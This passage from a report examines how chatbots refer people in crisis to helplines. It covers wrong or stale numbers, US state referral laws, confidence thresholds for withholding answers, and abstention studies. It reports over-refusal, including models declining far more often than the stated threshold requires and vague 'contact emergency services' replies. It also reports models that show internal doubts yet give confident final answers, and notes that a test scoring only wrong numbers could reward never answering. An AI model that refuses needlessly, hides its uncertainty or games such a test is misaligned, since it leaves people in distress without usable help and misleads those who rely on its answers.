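Travellers are a harder case because even the correct location may not give the best referral. A British tourist in Osaka needs the Japanese number to call an ambulance, but a Japanese-speaking volunteer may be little help if the tourist wants to talk through suicidal thoughts. Samaritans would be better, but short numbers such as its 116 123 often can't be dialled from abroad. Online chat may be the best option, and ThroughLine's directory records which services offer it.

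Finer location data wouldn't solve this. ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that Find A Helpline already collects city-level location data and anonymises it before storage. The app also requires the user's language and the kind of help they need, which only the user can provide. A simple fix is to show the country's name at the top of the panel, with a button to change it, so users can spot a mistake before dialling.

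Claude's prompts discourage it from asking questions. Under the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Claude should ask first only when it can't answer a request without the missing information, and should look up the person's location if it has a tool for that. This saves time for someone who wants a restaurant. For crisis lines, an operator could add an instruction to ask for the person's country first if Claude doesn't know it, or to give an international directory while asking.

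### The message for Türkiye

A panel can also correctly identify the danger and the country but show the wrong service. In *ChatGPT's su\*cide prevention hotline recommendation in Türkiye*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that ChatGPT's message about suicide risk gave the number of an organisation in Türkiye that combats violence against women. The user suggested replacing it with the emergency number 112 or Alo 183, a psychosocial support line.

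This is one undated report, and the forum closed the thread automatically after 20 hours. The post doesn't show whether the entry came from ThroughLine or from an older OpenAI list. If the report is accurate, the most likely cause is a gap in the directory. It may have had no other helpline for Türkiye, or the entry's label may have been too broad.

The number may well have been current, and the person who answered could perhaps have referred the caller elsewhere. But a suicidal man who saw that the line was for women facing violence might not have called at all, and every unnecessary call takes time from the women it serves. An audit that checked only whether the number worked and was Turkish would have missed the problem.

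Operators could list every country where the panel has no general crisis line and decide what to show there before users run into the problem. The national emergency number would usually be safer than a specialised helpline for a different problem. A forum thread that closes in under a day is a poor way to learn of bad referrals, so operators could also give users a button to report them.

### What the laws require

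Several American states now require some chatbots to refer people in crisis to help. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions came first. Both cover companion chatbots, which are built to maintain something like a human relationship with the user. It is debatable how far the laws apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people also use for company.

California's law allows a companion chatbot to talk to users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and to give a similar notice when they do.

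| | California, SB 243 | New York, General Business Law, article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Where the notice must send the user | Crisis service providers, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line | Crisis service providers such as 988, a crisis text line or other appropriate services |
| Must the number be current? | Not stated | Not stated |
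| Must the service be local? | Not stated | Not stated, though "appropriate" could support that reading |
| Who must check that the number works? | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who can enforce it | People injured by a violation, who can sue | The state's attorney general |

An operator could therefore argue that it had met the referral duty with a number it last checked years ago. A court might well disagree if the number had been disconnected, since a user who called it would not reach a provider. But the case would be argued only after a user had already called the number.

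New York's law also names a specific helpline, 988. This is safe for now, and the words "such as" leave room for another service. But if the number ever changed, the statute would be another outdated source listing the old one, and amending a law takes longer than editing a web page.

California requires operators to publish their protocols, which would let outsiders ask how operators choose and check the phone numbers they give. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. These will be the first regular public figures on how often the notices appear, but they won't show how many users the detectors missed or how many phone numbers were wrong. If a companion app in California repeated the mistake in ChatGPT's message for Türkiye, the message would still count as one referral issued.

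More states followed in 2026. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders, and for referring users to appropriate crisis resources. Including eating disorders extends the duty to a field where NEDA's old number still circulates. Oregon's SB 1546 imposes a similar basic duty. Under these laws, more conversations call for a referral, so operators have more numbers to keep current.

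The laws have created business for directories. ThroughLine advertises a free guide to complying with SB 243 on its website. An operator that buys a maintained directory to comply will probably have better numbers than the law requires, but a small company could paste a hotline number into its app and never update it.

A stricter rule need not create much work. A legislature could require the referral to work in the user's country and require the operator, or a directory acting for it, to confirm each number every three months. For 170 national crisis lines, that is 680 checks a year, or about 13 a week. The checker should contact each service's office, to keep the crisis line free for callers, and should confirm its hours and scope as well as its number. The operator could then publish the date of the last check beside each entry for regulators and callers to see.

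## Experiments on when a model should defer

When no panel of current helplines appears, the person depends on the model's reply. Sometimes the model should withhold the number and send the person to a better source. This avoids giving a wrong number, but it can delay the person or leave them with nothing to dial. The better choice depends on how likely the number is to be right and how good the other source is. Experiments suggest that models are poor at deciding when to withhold an answer, so operators should probably do much of the deciding for them.

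### Four forms of deferral

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a crisis line and hasn't said where they are. The chatbot could defer in any of these ways.

| Form of deferral | A typical reply | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that the fact may be out of date | "The number I learned may have changed, so please look it up" | Find a current source |
| Asking for the country | "Which country are you in?" | Answer, then wait for the number |
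| Pointing to a maintained directory | A link to a list of helplines by country | Open it and choose a service |
| Making a general suggestion | "Contact your local emergency services" | Find out which number that is |

A chatbot can also give a number and ask where the user is in the same reply: "In the United States, call 988. If you're somewhere else, tell me which country." This gives an American the number at once and is unlikely to mislead someone in Leeds. Labelling each number with its country prevents most of the harm from giving a number for the wrong place, but it doesn't help when the number is out of date.

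### The reject option

Statisticians call the choice to withhold an answer the reject option. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow (1970) with the best rule for using it, which weighs the harm of an error against the harm of not answering.

For a referral, let p be the probability that the number is right, B the benefit of a right number, C the harm of a wrong one and D the value of deferring. On average, stating the number is worth pB − (1 − p)C. The chatbot should state it only if that is more than D:

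pB − (1 − p)C > D, or equivalently p > (C + D)/(B + C)

Let B and C both equal 1, so a wrong number does as much harm as a right one does good. If the chatbot can only suggest vaguely that the person seek help, D might be 0.2, which makes the threshold (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. If it can link to a good local directory, D might be 0.9, which raises the threshold to 0.95. A better fallback justifies deferring more often. A chatbot with an 80% chance of being right should give the number if it has no directory, but link to a good directory instead if it has one.

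The threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong number does. This table keeps B at 1, and all its values are illustrative.

| Harm of a wrong number | No fallback (D = 0) | Vague suggestion (D = 0.2) | Good local directory (D = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (C = 0) | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| As large as the benefit of a right one (C = 1) | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Five times as large (C = 5) | 83% | 87% | 98% |

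The bottom row might suit a number now owned by a business that exploits callers. The top row is closer to a disconnected number with a clear recorded message, though even that wastes some time.

Giving both the number and the directory link changes the threshold only a little. Suppose everyone who reaches a wrong number then opens the link and gets its full value. With C at 1 and D at 0.9, the net harm of a wrong number falls to 0.1, but the threshold falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, because a remembered number adds little to a directory that good.

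### Whether models know when to hold back

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. One category, "stale", covered questions whose answers had changed since the models' latest knowledge cutoff.

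On the dataset of changing facts, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at holding back from answering when they should. Across the whole benchmark, larger Llama models were hardly any better at this than smaller ones.

Training two models to reason before answering made them worse at holding back, which they did 24% less, on average, than the models their developers had started from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem has no solution but still give one.

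A helpline question that doesn't name the country resembles the benchmark questions that leave out a necessary detail. In one family of models, Kirichenko and colleagues found that an early stage of training on example replies made the models much less likely to hold back from answering such questions. They suggest that the training examples included too few questions of this kind. If so, developers could teach models to ask for a missing country by adding examples in which asking is the right reply.

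Operators can help models defer when they should through instructions alone. A system prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, without much increase in needless caution. These results are dated, since the test used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but studies from 2026 have found related problems.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

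*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in a test's instructions, so that answering improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold. An operator could set a threshold for referrals too, for example by telling the model to give a phone number only if it is more than 95% sure of it.

This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it is 95% sure of are right. Suppose only 80% of the phone numbers it is 95% sure of are right. With B and C at 1, stating one is worth 0.6 on average, while the good directory is worth 0.9. A model that followed the instruction exactly would then leave people worse off than if it had sent them to the directory.

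Moon tested whether models follow such a threshold, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When the prompt set the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of factual questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share of questions declined, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points.

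Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models scored 0.037.

Larger models respond to a confidence threshold, but imperfectly. Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At 75% and 90%, though, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though the instructions required only a 10% chance of being right. If an operator writes a strict threshold into a prompt, the chatbot could therefore withhold correct phone numbers or still give wrong ones.

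Models seem to have some usable sense of their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, in which a model could abstain by choosing a fifth option to avoid an error. The researchers checked whether the model's confidence predicted that choice, after controlling for question difficulty. According to Moon, earlier work shows that confidence predicts when a model abstains and, in one model, causes it to abstain.

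An ordinary program can make the comparison instead. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that an answer from Qwen3-14B was correct, and a program showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer scored 0.15, a mistake scored −0.85 and withholding the answer scored zero, which is the rule above with B = 0.15, C = 0.85 and D = 0.

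The researchers compared the selector with a filter based on the model's own confidence, calibrated on 500 questions. The results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| TriviaQA | Model's own calibrated confidence | Separate selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 23.0% | 14.5% |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than the filter and made fewer mistakes. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, it still beat the filter but scored worse than giving no answers at all. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on TriviaQA. Moon saw a similar problem when moving an external threshold from TriviaQA to another set of questions. An operator who wanted a selector for helplines would therefore need to calibrate it on helpline questions, using recently checked numbers. Even on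 TriviaQA, the selector's accuracy of 85.5% is below the 95% threshold, so its error rate would be too high for phone numbers if a good directory were available.

### An age limit for remembered numbers

An operator can also estimate p from the age of the information, without consulting the model's confidence. By the earlier formula for stale lists, a number that was right at the model's effective cutoff has a chance of e^(−rt) of still being right t years later. It reaches its age limit when this chance falls to the threshold:

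t = −ln(threshold)/r

The table uses the illustrative rate of 0.05 and the higher rate from the six-country check, with B and C at 1.

| Rate of change per year | Age limit with only a vague suggestion (60%) | Age limit with a good directory (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10 years | about 12 months |
| 0.13 | about 4 years | about 5 months |

An operator with a good directory should therefore stop relying on a model's memorized numbers within about a year of the effective cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the effective cutoff for Wikipedia three to five years before the end of the training data. If the lag for helplines is even half as long, a new model would already be past that limit at release.

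An operator with no directory should usually let the chatbot give the old number, because a vague suggestion helps little. The exception is a number that could do serious harm if it were wrong. If a wrong number does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the ten-year limit falls to about three years.

Different facts need different limits. If a type of number changes only once in 200 years on average, the limit with a good directory is about ten years. National emergency numbers may change about that rarely, while shelters and their opening hours probably change much more often. An operator could sort its referral facts into a few groups and set a limit for each.

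Leaving this sorting to the model would be risky. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiments, models often responded that they lacked information about recent news but almost never did so for well-known facts. A helpline number that has stayed the same for 20 years resembles a well-known fact, so a model may give it without a warning even after the helpline closes. Adding today's date to the system prompt may not help much either, as Phan and Nguyen found with Vietnam's provinces.

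### What Claude's prompts say about its cutoff

In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to defer in some of these situations. The prompt gives the current date and a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of June 2026. Claude is supposed to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone today. For current news, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and point to web search.

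The prompt is stricter about specific details. If Claude gives a figure, name or web address it can't verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for the detail, it should say it "doesn't know rather than guessing". These instructions seem to cover helpline numbers, though the prompt doesn't mention phone numbers. The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has similar wording about the cutoff but leaves out both instructions.

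Both prompts also instruct Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff unless it can search. Suppose a young person tells Fable 5.1, with search off, that the 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth is back. They would be right, but the option returned three months after the cutoff, so Claude should neither confirm nor deny this. This is better than insisting that the option has gone, and the person can check by dialling 988.

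Instructions about the training cutoff won't help Claude catch a fact that went out of date before the cutoff, as NEDA's helpline number did. Claude could follow the instructions and still recommend the old helpline, because the date would give it no reason to doubt the number.

The Opus 5 prompt contains a better template for such corrections. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, then restored it on 1 July. The prompt includes this history, a warning that things may have changed since, and an instruction for Claude to search for newer information or suggest Anthropic's website. The NEDA correction has no such fallback. Adding an instruction to check the new charity's website would reduce the harm if the correction went out of date.

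Anthropic has also changed its instructions on asking clarifying questions. In February 2026 it told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to offer crisis resources directly to someone in crisis, "rather than postponing or asking for clarification". In its November prompt for Opus 5, it says only that Claude can offer resources directly if the person is clearly in crisis. When someone asks about suicide for research or general information, Claude should offer to help find support but not list specific services unless asked.

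By contrast, if a parent asks about a child's dose without giving an age or weight, Anthropic tells Claude to ask for both. The difference makes sense because no dose is safe without those details, while a number labelled with its country can be useful before the person replies.

### What people do with a referral

The value of deferring depends on what the person does next. An Irish messaging service reported a rise in young people coming to it from AI chatbots "at a higher rate of distress" (Casey, October 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). The service said these young people take longer to calm, and that it contacts the emergency services when it can't calm them.

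So some people act on a chatbot's referral. But a helpline can't tell what share do, because it never hears from those who ignore the suggestion. The rise may also reflect more people using chatbots.

The higher distress may arise because chatbots refer only the people who show the clearest signs of danger, or because people talk to a chatbot for a long time and contact a helpline only when they feel much worse. If the delay is the cause, chatbots should offer a referral earlier, but if chatbots are picking out the most distressed users, earlier referrals might bring more people to helplines without making the conversations easier.

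A service also needs enough capacity to help the people a chatbot sends. NEDA's helpline was already struggling to answer everyone before it closed. A directory of correct phone numbers is worth less than 0.9 if nobody answers, so an operator that expects to send many people to a service should ask whether it can handle them.

The form of the referral probably matters too. Someone who can barely concentrate may manage to tap a link but not to copy ten digits, and may find a general suggestion to seek help even harder to act on. An operator could test this by showing the number to some people as plain text and to others as a one-tap link. Withholding the number from a comparison group would be hard to justify.

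Such an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 10% called when the number was shown as plain text and 15% called when it was shown as a link. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, a large chatbot could have enough participants within a week. The helpline would also need to count how many calls from each group reached a person, because people may tap to call and then hang up before anyone answers.

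Findings from search engines or social media would be only a rough guide to chatbots. People expect a list of links from a search engine, so a helpline at the top of the page is one result among many. In a chatbot, the referral interrupts a conversation that the person may want to continue.

### When deferral costs too much

The strongest argument for deferral is that a chatbot that withholds a doubtful number can't send someone in distress to a stranger or a sex line. This matters most for small services, whose numbers a model is likely to have wrong.

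The argument weakens when time is short. Someone who needs an ambulance may lose minutes opening a directory and choosing from it. If that cuts the directory's value from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold for stating the number falls from 95% to 75%. A model is also more likely to be right about an emergency number than about a shelter's, because emergency numbers rarely change and appear on many pages. The chatbot should therefore give the emergency number immediately if it knows the user's country.

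Asking for the user's country is worthwhile only if enough people reply. Suppose a right number scores 1, a wrong number −1 and no number 0, and the chatbot gives the right number 98% of the time once it knows the country. Each reply then scores 0.96 on average. If 80% of people reply and the others get no number, asking scores about 0.77, and assuming a country is better only if it gives the right number more than 88% of the time. A product with 90% of its users in the United States would be right about 88% of the time by assuming that everyone is there, so the two approaches would do about equally well. If only half of people reply, the threshold falls to 74% and assuming is better. The chatbot can avoid choosing between them by giving the American number, saying which country it is for, and asking for the user's country in the same message.

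"Contact your local emergency services" is the weakest form of deferral. It may be enough for someone at home who knows the number, but a tourist in Seoul may not know the number for an ambulance. For someone who doesn't need an ambulance but wants to talk to a person overnight, it is close to no referral at all. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that this failure is frequent, even though chatbots are good at spotting distress.

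A test that counts only wrong phone numbers could encourage such vagueness, because a chatbot that never gives a number gets a perfect score. A test that scores a mistake the same as an abstention rewards guessing, as Terven and colleagues note. An auditor could avoid both problems by scoring replies with the values used here: 1 for a right number, −1 for a wrong one, 0.9 for a good local directory and 0.2 for a vague suggestion.

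| Chatbot's replies to 100 requests | Wrong numbers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vague suggestions | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90 right numbers, 10 wrong ones | 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 links to a good local directory | 0 | 0.90 |
| 60 right numbers, 40 links to the directory | 0 | 0.96 |
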